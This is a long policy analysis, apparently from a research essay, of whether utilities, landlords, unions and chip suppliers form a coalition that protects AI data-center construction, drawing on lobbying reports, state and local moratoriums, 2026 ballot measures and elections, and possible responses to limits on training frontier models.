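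| Energy suppliers, equipment makers, labor and others | 6 |

Those organizations spent about $42.4 million on lobbying that quarter. As Shimel warns, that total covers their lobbying on every issue and may count some payments twice. Cama found only about three dozen companies that named the bill. Shimel's count was higher, probably because Shimel searched for both the bill's number and its title.

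Individual reports fit Shimel's description. The *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Kenneth Lynch signed on July 20, apparently for an electric utility, lists H.R. 9340 among dozens of energy bills. Another *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Allegra Han signed the same day for a different office, has almost the same list, including the same misprint in one bill's number. The two reports may share a client, or one list may have been copied from the other, so Shimel was right to count organizations separately from reports. A third *Lobbying Report* (2026) from that day, by Sam Hodas, appears to come from a company that sells both electricity and gas, and it also lists H.R. 9340.

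On August 17, almost three weeks after Cama's article appeared, Tom Lawler signed another *Lobbying Report* (2026) that names the bill. Unless it corrects an earlier report, late filings have pushed the number above 53. Four reports are too few to confirm Shimel's count, but nothing in them suggests it was too high.

None of the four shows which side its client took. The 22 electricity organizations may have supported the bill because it would protect them when a data center fails, wanted to change it, or both. The bill brought together many of the groups in the supposed coalition, but their aims differed. Utilities want to build and be sure of repayment, while data centers want power quickly at a fair price.

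### Whether these groups lobby on AI models

Lobbying on data centers doesn't necessarily help AI developers avoid limits on their models. The reports from Lynch, Han, Hodas and Lawler and from the American Public Power Association deal mostly with power supply, permits, taxes, cybersecurity and the environment. They contain no bill on frontier AI safety, no proposal for federal law to override state AI laws, and no limit on training.

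AI appears in the lobbying reports mainly as a source of electricity demand. Hodas' report lists AI with load growth and reliability. Lawler's lists "Powering AI" and a bill on liquid cooling. Lynch's and Han's list "Artificial intelligence issues generally" directly above load growth and data centers. The public power association discusses data centers only because they raise electricity prices.

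Larreal and colleagues read many more reports, from the end of 2025, and quote similar wording. Exelon lobbied on "data center load growth matters." Ecolab, which sells cooling services, discussed water and energy efficiency, and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy discussed delivering energy to data centers.

AI companies, by contrast, do report lobbying on their models, so such issues can be listed on the disclosure form when a client cares about them. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Google lobbied on at least a dozen federal bills about AI and children's online safety in late 2025.

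Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsored the GRID Act, which would require new data centers to build their own power supply. Lynch's and Han's reports both list that bill, but neither lists the bill the same senators introduced in 2025 that would make developers of the most advanced AI systems submit those systems to a federal testing program.

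This evidence has serious gaps. Five reports are a small sample from more than 200 organizations, and none appears to come from a landlord or a union. Cama confirms that real estate developers and unions lobbied on data-center legislation, but that doesn't show what else they discussed. The phrase "Artificial intelligence issues generally" could cover almost any discussion of AI. Lynch's report also lists the annual defense bill without specifying which parts mattered to the client, and Congress uses that bill to pass many kinds of measures, including chip controls.

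Organizations may also have said nothing about training limits only because no such limit was close to passing, and few companies pay lobbyists to fight a bill that doesn't exist. However, many organizations named the national construction moratorium in their reports even though the leaders of both parties didn't support it. Some were environmental groups, but the electrical workers' union was lobbying against it. Organizations sometimes respond to an unlikely bill if it threatens them directly, so their silence about training limits is weak evidence that they don't feel threatened by them. Their silence about overriding state AI laws is somewhat more informative, because Congress seriously debated an override in 2025.

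A trade group can also lobby on an issue so that its members don't have to. In its report for the last quarter of 2025, which covered $3.4 million of lobbying, Google mentioned data centers only once, and then only foreign ones, as Larreal and colleagues point out. Yet it belonged to two groups that campaign for American data centers. A utility could leave AI regulation to others in the same way. The AI Infrastructure Coalition promotes the AI Action Plan, which deals mainly with areas such as energy and research but also recommends against sending federal AI money to states with burdensome AI regulations. Duke Energy and Digital Realty belong to the coalition, even if their own reports never name an AI law. Relying on the coalition to lobby on those laws would be the free riding Olson described, but a utility with no interest in AI laws would also leave them out of its reports.

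## Whether the coalition has stopped data-center moratoriums

The fifth step of the coalition claim is that this lobbying works. Construction moratoriums are a good test because they threaten almost every group in the supposed coalition. They were also widely proposed in 2026, by lawmakers from small townships to Congress. The test has to include moratoriums that took effect as well as ones that failed, since a list of only failed bills would make any opponent look powerful.

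### Maine

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. In the first half of 2026, its legislature passed a bill to stop permits for data centers until November 2027. Building unions had withdrawn their support once the bill included a ban. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it didn't exempt one project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

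The legislature passed the bill without the unions' support, but Governor Mills vetoed it because one community wanted a data center. Host communities belong to the supposed coalition, so the veto supports the claim, though Mills' reason implies that she might have signed a bill with a single exemption. The unions may have influenced her too, since governors don't always give all their reasons.

The victory may not last. Maine's next governor, Hannah Pingree, who was elected in November, has called for a pause on data-center construction (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

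### New York

New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data-center permits in early June 2026, according to *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). The bill covered new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul issued her own order on July 14, before the bill reached her, which made New York the first state with a statewide moratorium.

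Hochul's order is narrower than the bill. It applies only to data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts, and it pauses only the environmental permits that a state agency has discretion to refuse. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that local permitting can continue and that the order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. The order also exempts any project whose state application was already complete.

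However, the order could last longer than the bill's freeze. Hochul described the pause as lasting about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that it has no fixed end date. The pause ends when a state agency finishes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and host communities, and such studies often run late.

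Hochul justified the moratorium by saying that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," a depleted water supply or noise, according to King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that projects needing nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid in May, and that more than 8 gigawatts of this demand had joined the queue in 2025.

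Opponents of the pause complained mostly about lost investment and the precedent for other states. They may have won some of the order's exemptions, and the order may have been a way for Hochul to avoid signing the bill. The Rockland County Business Journal predicted on the day of the order that she would veto the bill. But the industry failed to keep frontier AI out of the pause, since the 50-megawatt threshold still covers nearly every site that matters for it.

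Hochul has yet to decide on the legislature's version. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with strict rules for data centers, presumably the one from June, had not yet reached her desk as of December 2. Many upstate residents and environmental groups want her to sign it.

### Texas

Texas matters more to the buildout than New York does. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure will go to Texas. In June 2026, Governor Greg Abbott had asked only for conditions on construction, but on August 3 he told the state's utility regulator and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving data-center connections until they had audited every project in the queue. Developers had to disclose their water use, cooling technology, tax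 breaks and owners.

The halt interrupted ERCOT's plan to connect data centers in groups. ERCOT had been about to tell developers which projects qualified for the first group, called Batch Zero. Webb's *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (2026) reports that officials thought as much as 200 gigawatts might qualify and that developers would probably build about 65 gigawatts of it by 2032. Even 65 gigawatts is more than five times New York's whole queue. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that the halt could delay about 300 large projects but didn't cover many others.

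On September 21 Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, saying data centers had to "pay their own way" and protect the grid and water supply. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, calls the order the latest in a series of escalating steps before the November election. Abbott had good reason to worry about the election, since a July Fox News poll had put him only one point ahead of his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa. She wanted a full moratorium and complained that Abbott's pause "could be for one day."

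The pause on environmental permits lasted about two months. Abbott lost the election on November 3, and by November 18 state regulators were reviewing permits again, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The audits may have been far enough along by then for reviews to resume. But the timing also fits the simpler explanation that Abbott wanted to look tough on data centers until the election was over.

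A Republican governor who had courted utilities, landlords and developers issued the August order even though they had strong reasons to fight it. This is a clear failure of the fifth step, at least for a few months. Investors seem to expect more trouble. Bickerton reports that Morgan Stanley analysts named the power companies Vistra, NRG, Constellation and Talen among those that a change in Texas policy could hurt.

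Hinojosa has promised to stop new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. Her conditions include skilled union labor, an end to subsidies and proof that households won't pay more for electricity or water. The labor condition could divide the building trades, who would lose work during the pause but gain a large advantage over nonunion contractors afterward. She may also struggle to enforce the pause, because Abbott's appointees run many Texas agencies and serve fixed terms.

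### The national moratorium bill

The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442) is much broader than either state's pause. According to Brookings, it covers data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts that use either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, as well as facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. The ban would end only when Congress passed AI legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people."

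The electricians' and pipefitters' unions lobbied against a national moratorium, and the bill has not advanced. But it had little support to begin with. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reports that Representative Frank Pallone won over few colleagues when he endorsed a national moratorium in June. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment."

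There are at least three other explanations for the bill's failure. President Trump supports the buildout and would probably veto a moratorium. The leaders of both parties oppose one or avoid endorsing it. Many lawmakers also fear that a halt would let China take the lead in AI, a concern Brookings found in both parties. Any of these might have been enough to stop the bill without opposition from unions or utilities.

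How much we should learn from the failure depends on a ratio:

*chance that the bill fails if the coalition is powerful ÷ chance that it fails if the coalition is weak*

Suppose a proposed moratorium would fail 99 percent of the time if the coalition is powerful and 97 percent of the time if it is weak (invented figures). The ratio is 1.02, so a failed proposal is very weak evidence that the coalition is powerful. A moratorium that takes effect can be stronger evidence. If a powerful coalition would fail to stop an order like Hochul's 10 percent of the time, and a weak one 40 percent of the time, the order cuts the odds that the coalition is powerful in New York to a quarter of what they were.

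Colorado's failed bill is better evidence of influence than the national one because it had a real chance of passing, and its sponsor said she couldn't pass it without labor's support.

### How many local moratoriums there are

Cities, counties and townships have adopted far more moratoriums than states, but published counts vary widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted 54 in late July 2026, while Brookings reported 100 or more the same week. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) had already counted 222 communities in 30 states by the end of April.

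Bommarito's total is the highest partly because it includes moratoriums on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. Data centers account for most of the total, or more than 111 moratoriums. Bommarito found data-center moratoriums in 24 places in Georgia and 34 in Michigan. Together, those 58 places exceed the Bipartisan Policy Center's total for the whole country.

The lower count must therefore use a narrower definition or a less complete search. Many moratoriums are short. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted one for 100 days in July 2025, and a list of moratoriums in force would omit it once it expired. Researchers also have to decide whether to include permanent bans, zoning limits and votes by very small townships. Bommarito worked from about 4,400 documents, which probably included places that a search of news articles would miss. "Well over 100 by mid-2026" is a fair summary.

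The increase in moratoriums is clearer than their total number. Of the 213 moratoriums of all kinds that Bommarito could date, local governments adopted 59 in 2025, or about 5 a month, and 130 in the first four months of 2026, or more than 30 a month.

Few of these places faced the whole coalition. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, notes that lobbying hundreds of local governments at once is complicated for the industry, and opponents who live nearby have a better chance of influencing a local decision. That fits Olson's theory about small groups. Courts also help opponents, because judges in most states will uphold a moratorium if local officials could reasonably have thought it served a planning purpose.

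In two important data-center states, local governments can't adopt moratoriums. Virginia's supreme court ruled in 1975 that Fairfax County had no power to freeze development applications. Loudoun County concluded that it couldn't legally impose a moratorium, and instead ended developers' automatic right to build data centers on certain land. The absence of moratoriums in Virginia therefore doesn't show the industry's influence, since the ruling predates the industry. Bommarito found that Pennsylvania also bars local moratoriums.

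### What voters and polls say

Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted on a permanent ban on data centers in June 2026. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reported that early results pointed to an easy win, and the ban passed. Its organizers hoped other cities would copy it, and neighboring Alhambra did so in November.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, including Alhambra's. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that voters chose to limit data centers in 40 of the 41 votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

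Across the 41 measures, voters approved 27 of the 28 in which a "yes" vote meant limiting data centers and rejected all 13 in which it meant allowing or supporting them. Voters often reject measures they don't understand, but that can't explain these results, because they approved nearly all the limits.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists several towns that banned all data centers and others that banned those above 25 megawatts. A co-founder of the campaign group Conserve Ohio told Ruddock that the vote was more than 70 percent in five of the Ohio towns. Joliet, Illinois, where union members had campaigned for a data center, also voted against the industry.

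These places don't represent the whole country. In a September count, residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, so most votes took place where opponents had already organized. Some measures were also only advisory. But a strong coalition should have won more than one of 41, especially since a single company could easily outspend a group of neighbors in a town of a few thousand.

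Polls suggest that dislike of data centers is widespread. In May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Eight months earlier, a poll cited by Fortune (2025) had found that 44 percent would welcome a data center nearby. The two polls asked questions too different to show how much opinion changed, but opposition has probably grown. In an August poll of Texas voters, 57 percent opposed a data center in their community and 30 percent supported one.

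People who don't want a data center nearby may not mind one elsewhere, so these polls are weak evidence of support for a statewide or national halt. An October poll from Bowling Green State University is more relevant. It found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

Ohio still has no statewide ban. Campaigners tried to put a constitutional amendment against data centers above 25 megawatts on the ballot, but didn't collect the required 413,487 signatures by July 1. They now hope to get it on the November 2027 ballot. The legislature has not passed its data-center bill, which hundreds of lobbyists are working on. The coalition claim predicts this kind of gap between public opinion and policy, but legislatures often ignore popular ideas even when there is little lobbying.

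### Canceled projects

Bommarito cites an estimate by the research group Data Center Watch that $64 billion worth of projects had been blocked or delayed as of early 2025. The estimate given earlier, in connection with landlords, for projects halted in the third quarter of 2026 is also $64 billion. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have reused the older number.

If the newer figure is right, it equals about a third of what the four largest hyperscalers spend in a quarter. That comparison exaggerates the damage, because a project's announced value covers many years of spending and a developer who loses one site often builds on another. Some projects also stop partly because they can't get power, tenants or loans, rather than because of local opposition alone.

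Data-center construction has hardly suffered so far. Spending on data-center buildings nearly doubled in the year to October 2026, while local moratoriums spread faster than ever. Brookings expects the moratoriums to have little effect on projects already underway. The industry can apparently lose many local fights and still build at a record pace, as long as enough places approve its projects. The moratoriums may affect construction later, since most of the spending on a site that fails to get a permit this year would have come in 2027 and 2028.

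### The November 2026 elections

Two rival networks of AI super PACs spent a combined $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules for AI, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

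Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, its most in any competitive general-election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." The network did better in a June primary in New York, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million to help him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained little. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

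Leading the Future got most of its money from the AI industry, so its poor results are stronger evidence against that industry's influence than against the influence of utilities or unions, which have older ties to both parties.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "boosters" of AI. That doesn't show that they lost because they supported AI, since Democrats had a very good year and Republicans in Congress are generally friendlier to data centers. If 80 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect 12 of 15 losers to be boosters even if no voter cared about AI. The label is also fairly crude, because it includes Gabe Evans of Colorado, who had sponsored the bill to protect households from the cost of data centers.

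The ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding only about data centers, but the races for governor may matter more for policy. Besides Hinojosa and Pingree, Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a pause. Candidates with similar views looked likely to win in Kansas and Alaska when Ruddock wrote two days after the election.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. If Pallone chairs the energy committee, as its senior Democrat normally would, he could give the moratorium bill a hearing. Making it law would be much harder, because the bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

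Conditions on construction have a much better chance of passing than a moratorium. The bill on household electricity costs has support from both parties, and a Democratic majority may want a stricter version. Committees can demand documents from utilities and data-center companies without the president's approval.

### How pauses ended in Singapore and Dublin

Singapore paused data-center approvals from 2019 to 2022 because the facilities used a lot of land and electricity on a small island. By 2020 they used about 7 percent of its electricity. In 2023 the government chose four proposals totaling about 80 megawatts, from Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. The next year it announced plans for at least 300 more megawatts, with high standards for energy efficiency.

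While Singapore paused data-center approvals, much of the demand moved across the border to Johor, Malaysia. Singapore's government worried about falling behind as a technology hub, so it had its own reason to resume them. Its response is closer to the structural power that Colgan and colleagues describe than to a lobbying victory.

Ireland's energy regulator considered a moratorium in 2021 because of problems with the grid around Dublin, but rejected it. Instead, it told grid operators to favor data centers that were outside congested parts of the grid or could supply their own power. The national grid operator, EirGrid, then indicated that it wouldn't connect new data centers around Dublin until about 2028. Projects that already had contracts kept growing, and data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 22 percent in 2024.

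In December 2025 the regulator replaced the earlier policy with national conditions. New data centers must provide generation or storage to match their demand, on site or nearby, and eventually get 80 percent of their electricity from new renewable projects in Ireland. A large company can meet those terms more easily than a small one.

Both governments first paused new data centers and then allowed them under conditions, and New York's order seems designed to do the same. If American moratoriums follow that pattern, landlords and hyperscalers with money and existing sites will cope fairly well. Electricians would lose work during the pause regardless of what followed it.

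### Where the coalition is strong

The coalition does best in state legislatures. Data-center bills in Colorado, Illinois and Ohio stalled in 2026, and Virginia's legislature kept the state's tax exemption for data centers, though it added a tax on electricity. Opponents of a bill have many chances to stop it in a legislature, and unions and utilities have known the members for years.

Governors have been less dependable allies for the coalition. Hochul and Abbott, who were both facing an election that year, imposed pauses by order, so opponents had no committee or floor vote in which to stop them. Maine's governor decided against a pause, but for the sake of a single project.

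The moratorium bill in Congress never got close to a vote, so the industry hasn't had to defeat it. Congress is therefore the safest level of government for data centers so far, but the coalition deserves little of the credit. The coalition also didn't win a single committee vote against the bill on electricity costs.

The coalition has lost most often in towns and counties, and almost every time voters decided directly. The obvious response is to ask state legislatures to override local governments. Bommarito found only one state that had overridden local moratoriums for a particular industry by April 2026. Trying to pass such laws in more states would be a much harder test of the coalition's strength than defending the status quo, because the coalition would need legislatures to pass bills and governors to sign them.

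## Whether the coalition would resist limits on training frontier models

The fights of 2025 and 2026 were mostly about buildings, electricity bills and taxes. People who want to slow AI because they consider it dangerous usually want a limit on training instead. Congress has never come close to passing one, so nobody knows how utilities, landlords or unions would respond. Their finances offer some clues, as do the reactions of investors and chipmakers in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development.

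### How a training limit could work

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they eventually decide it is too dangerous. Under the paper's plan, governments would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. To prevent secret violations, they would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and make sure new chips went only to those sites. They would also restrict research that undermined the cap, such as ways to train one model across many small clusters, and let rival countries check that they were complying.

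Companies could keep running existing models, which Barnett assumes are not dangerous enough to restrict. Inference is also much harder to police than training, because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a small cluster can run it.

The cap would probably have to fall over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> within three years to block models with the same abilities, so it would apply to more companies over time. This is one reason the plan also restricts research.

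The paper lists 15 developments that could leave governments without the option of restraint, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI, together with public support for it, as difficult to reverse, and AI companies' influence as reversible. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Barnett also says that each of these two developments makes the other worse, so the companies' influence may be harder to reverse than its rating suggests.

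Barnett comes closest to the coalition claim when discussing dependence, pointing out that people will make large investments, such as today's data centers, on the assumption that AI will keep improving. But Barnett discusses lobbying only by AI companies and doesn't analyze utilities, landlords or unions. Their stakes differ from the developers' because a utility, for example, needs data centers to keep buying power, which they could do for decades without better models.

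### Who would lose from each kind of slowdown

The table applies the earlier findings about each group's income to four kinds of slowdown. It covers the first few years and assumes the training limit still permits inference.

| Group | Training limit | Construction moratorium | Conditions on construction | Limits on chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities that build power plants | Nearly unaffected, unless companies order fewer sites | Lose growth, keep profit on existing plant | May gain, since minimum bills protect them | Nearly unaffected |
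| Independent power producers | Lose if demand forecasts and power prices fall | Lose expected price increases | Lose if data centers must bring new power plants | Nearly unaffected |
| Chipmakers | Lose soon, if customers cut orders | Lose some orders, still sell upgrades | Nearly unaffected | Lose foreign sales |
| Turbine and cooling suppliers | Lose once their order books shrink | Lose once their order books shrink | May gain if sites need their own power | Nearly unaffected |
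| Landlords with land to develop | Lose if tenants drop planned sites | Lose projects, gain rent on finished space | Pay somewhat more | Nearly unaffected |
| Owners of finished buildings only | Lose some pricing power if training sites turn to inference | May gain from scarcity | May gain, since new rivals pay more | Nearly unaffected |
| Building trades | Nearly unaffected, unless projects stop | Lose work within months | May gain from labor standards | Nearly unaffected |
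| Counties with many data centers | Lose tax revenue if chip purchases slow | Nearly unaffected while owners upgrade chips | Nearly unaffected | Nearly unaffected |
| Hyperscalers | May gain by spending less, unless AI revenue suffers | Lose room to grow | Pay somewhat more | May gain, since more chips are left for them |
| Frontier AI developers | Lose their main way of improving models | Lose access to new computing | Pay somewhat more | May gain, since Chinese rivals fall behind |

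A training limit would directly hurt only frontier developers. Most of the other groups would lose only if the limit led companies to buy fewer chips or build fewer data centers.

Barnett's plan could also shift business within the industry. The paper recommends limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing from large cloud companies, because large sites are easier to track. That would help the cloud companies but make Nvidia more dependent on them, so Nvidia might fight this part of the plan even if the cap itself cost it little.

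### Would companies build less?

Hyperscalers are spending more than $700 billion this year, partly because they expect better models to attract more customers. If a rule stopped the models from improving, the companies might cancel their next round of projects. Chip orders would fall first. Developers would then lose tenants, electricians would lose jobs, and utilities would have less to build. By this argument, a training limit would eventually threaten nearly everyone a construction moratorium would.

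On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, giving investors reason to consider that possibility. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed.

Chipmakers' shares fell on Monday. Nvidia closed down 3.4 percent, losing $177 billion of its market value, and ASML fell 7.3 percent, according to Zheng (2026) in *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *Siemens Energy* (2026), a German market report, records an 8 percent fall in the shares of that company, which makes gas turbines, and attributes it to worries about AI. But three of the four hyperscalers were up by late morning in New York: Alphabet by almost 2 percent, Microsoft by 1.6 percent and Meta by about 1.4 percent. Amazon was down about 1.6 percent, according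 to Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, which is also the source for the other three figures.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers would stop building and "just digest what they have." Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell. He compared this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse construction after the pandemic, when its cash flow rose because it kept using the warehouses it had. If Luria is right, a training limit would hurt suppliers badly, but the hyperscalers, which pay for most of the buildout, might not fight it very hard.

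Another analyst, Dan Ives, doubted that spending would fall at all, arguing that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. That is a reasonable argument about a voluntary slowdown, but a legal limit would bind Meta too.

The day's trading is suggestive at best. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, and the interest rate on ten-year government bonds had reached 5 percent. Both would normally hurt most shares, so they don't easily explain why Microsoft rose while Nvidia fell, though higher interest rates do hurt companies that borrow heavily to build. Luria also doubted that the AI companies would really slow down, since none had announced a halt to training. A binding law might have moved prices much more.

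Fear of construction bans seems to have hurt stocks more than executives' statements did in September. In early November the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent after voters backed limits on data centers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that Democratic victories had raised the possibility of forced pauses in construction. On September 14, after the executives' statements, the Nasdaq lost only 0.6 percent, even though it includes more technology companies. The comparison is rough because the November fall followed actual elections.

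Power companies are also sensitive to doubts about AI demand, whatever causes them. Morningstar's *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts* (2026) reports that shares of Constellation Energy, which sells power at market prices, fell more than 3.5 percent on November 17 as traders waited for news about large new customers.

### Whether inference would fill the gap

Suppliers would lose much less if the computing freed by a training limit went to inference. How quickly that happened would depend on how much computing goes to training now, and estimates of that share vary with whose computers they cover. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in late 2025 that inference would account for about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025. A frontier developer can have the opposite split. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly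 $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the research and training money went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. OpenAI serves many more people now, so its inference share has probably grown.

AI made up about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. If half of that was training and research, those uses made up about an eighth of all workloads. Limits on training would therefore threaten owners of existing data centers less than suppliers, because AI drives most new construction.

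Suppose AI companies have 100 units of computing. They use a third for training and research and the rest for inference, and their needs for both double every year. A strict limit then stops all training and research.

| | Units added without the limit | Units added with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 33 |
| Second year | 200 | 133 |

In the first year inference needs 67 more units, but the limit has freed 33, so companies buy only the other 33, two-thirds less than they would have bought without the limit. In the second year they buy one-third less than they would have without it, but still more than they would have bought in the first year without it.

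A utility with long contracts could easily get through such a dip, but a chipmaker would have a terrible year, especially Nvidia, which has large commitments to suppliers. The loss would be smaller than in this example if the rule stopped only the largest training runs, since companies could continue smaller ones, and larger if demand for inference is growing mainly because models keep improving. If that demand grew only 20 percent a year, it would take more than two years to use the computing freed from training, and companies would need little new equipment until then.

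Chipmakers would have a clear reason to fight a training limit. Utilities, landlords and building unions would have a weaker one, at least until customers started canceling projects. Officials might hesitate to impose a limit even without lobbying. If a few executives' statements can erase $177 billion of Nvidia's value in a day, a president may well worry about what a law would do to voters' retirement savings.

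### OpenAI's pauses and Nvidia's response

OpenAI briefly paused some of its own training twice in 2026. In August, it paused some training runs for two weeks over cybersecurity concerns (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). In September, it stopped training more capable models after a further incident (*OpenAI pausiert Training neuer KI-Modelle nach weiterem Vorfall*, 2026). OpenAI says the second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

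Neither pause seems to have hurt chipmakers for long. Nvidia's shares fell for seven straight trading days around the August announcement, but the decline apparently began before it. The shares rose 8.7 percent on August 27 because Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70 percent for its 2028 fiscal year. *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫* (Zheng, 2026) reports that they also rose on five straight trading days from September 30 to October 6.

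Chipmakers' shares fell on October 8 after reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly $20 billion below outsiders' expectations. Nvidia lost 2.9 percent, and Broadcom, which is developing an inference chip with OpenAI, lost 4.4 percent. Investors seemed to worry more about whether OpenAI could pay for its chips than about two weeks without training. A long training limit could revive that worry. Nvidia owns part of OpenAI and was reportedly considering guarantees for $250 billion of OpenAI's data-center projects. It could lose a lot of money if a limit kept OpenAI from earning enough to pay for them.

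The pauses are weak evidence about how the coalition would respond to a training limit. They were short and voluntary, affected only one company, and gave nobody a reason to cancel a chip order or a lease. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, and OpenAI could use some of the chips for other work during that time.

In September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the panic had created a false choice between rapid innovation and safety. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report in which he argued against slowing down: "Run as fast as you can." *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that President Trump and Chinese authorities also dismissed the calls for a slowdown.

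The coalition claim is that suppliers would side with AI companies against restraint. But in September the most important supplier opposed a slowdown that the heads of three leading AI companies said they wanted. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and they may still do so when an actual bill is introduced, since it is easy to endorse a slowdown in principle. OpenAI's president had also helped found Leading the Future, which favors light regulation. Still, the developers' statements could make it harder for suppliers to argue that a training limit would be absurd.

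### Should people worried about AI support construction moratoriums?

People who want to slow AI for safety reasons disagree about construction moratoriums, partly because a moratorium restricts data centers rather than models.

Supporters see a chance to use public anger that safety advocates could not have created themselves. In March 2026, about 200 people joined a San Francisco protest that Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the largest AI safety protest in US history. Six months earlier, hundreds attended a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. More than 100 spoke against a data center, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. The township later adopted a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew.

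A moratorium could also be a bargaining tool. The national bill would keep its ban in place until Congress passed AI legislation, so companies that wanted to build would have a reason to accept safety rules. From the left, Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* describes a moratorium as leverage for democratic control of AI rather than a goal in itself.

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who wrote the Asterisk article, shares many of Sanders' worries but opposes the bill. She argues that it tries to limit what models can do by limiting computing, which it does by regulating buildings, and that each step loses some of the effect. Developers would build elsewhere, such as in the Middle East, where data-center capacity may grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. The bill tries to prevent this by restricting exports of computing equipment to countries without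 similar rules, but Purser thinks that would use up American influence on domestic priorities such as union labor, which have nothing to do with AI safety.

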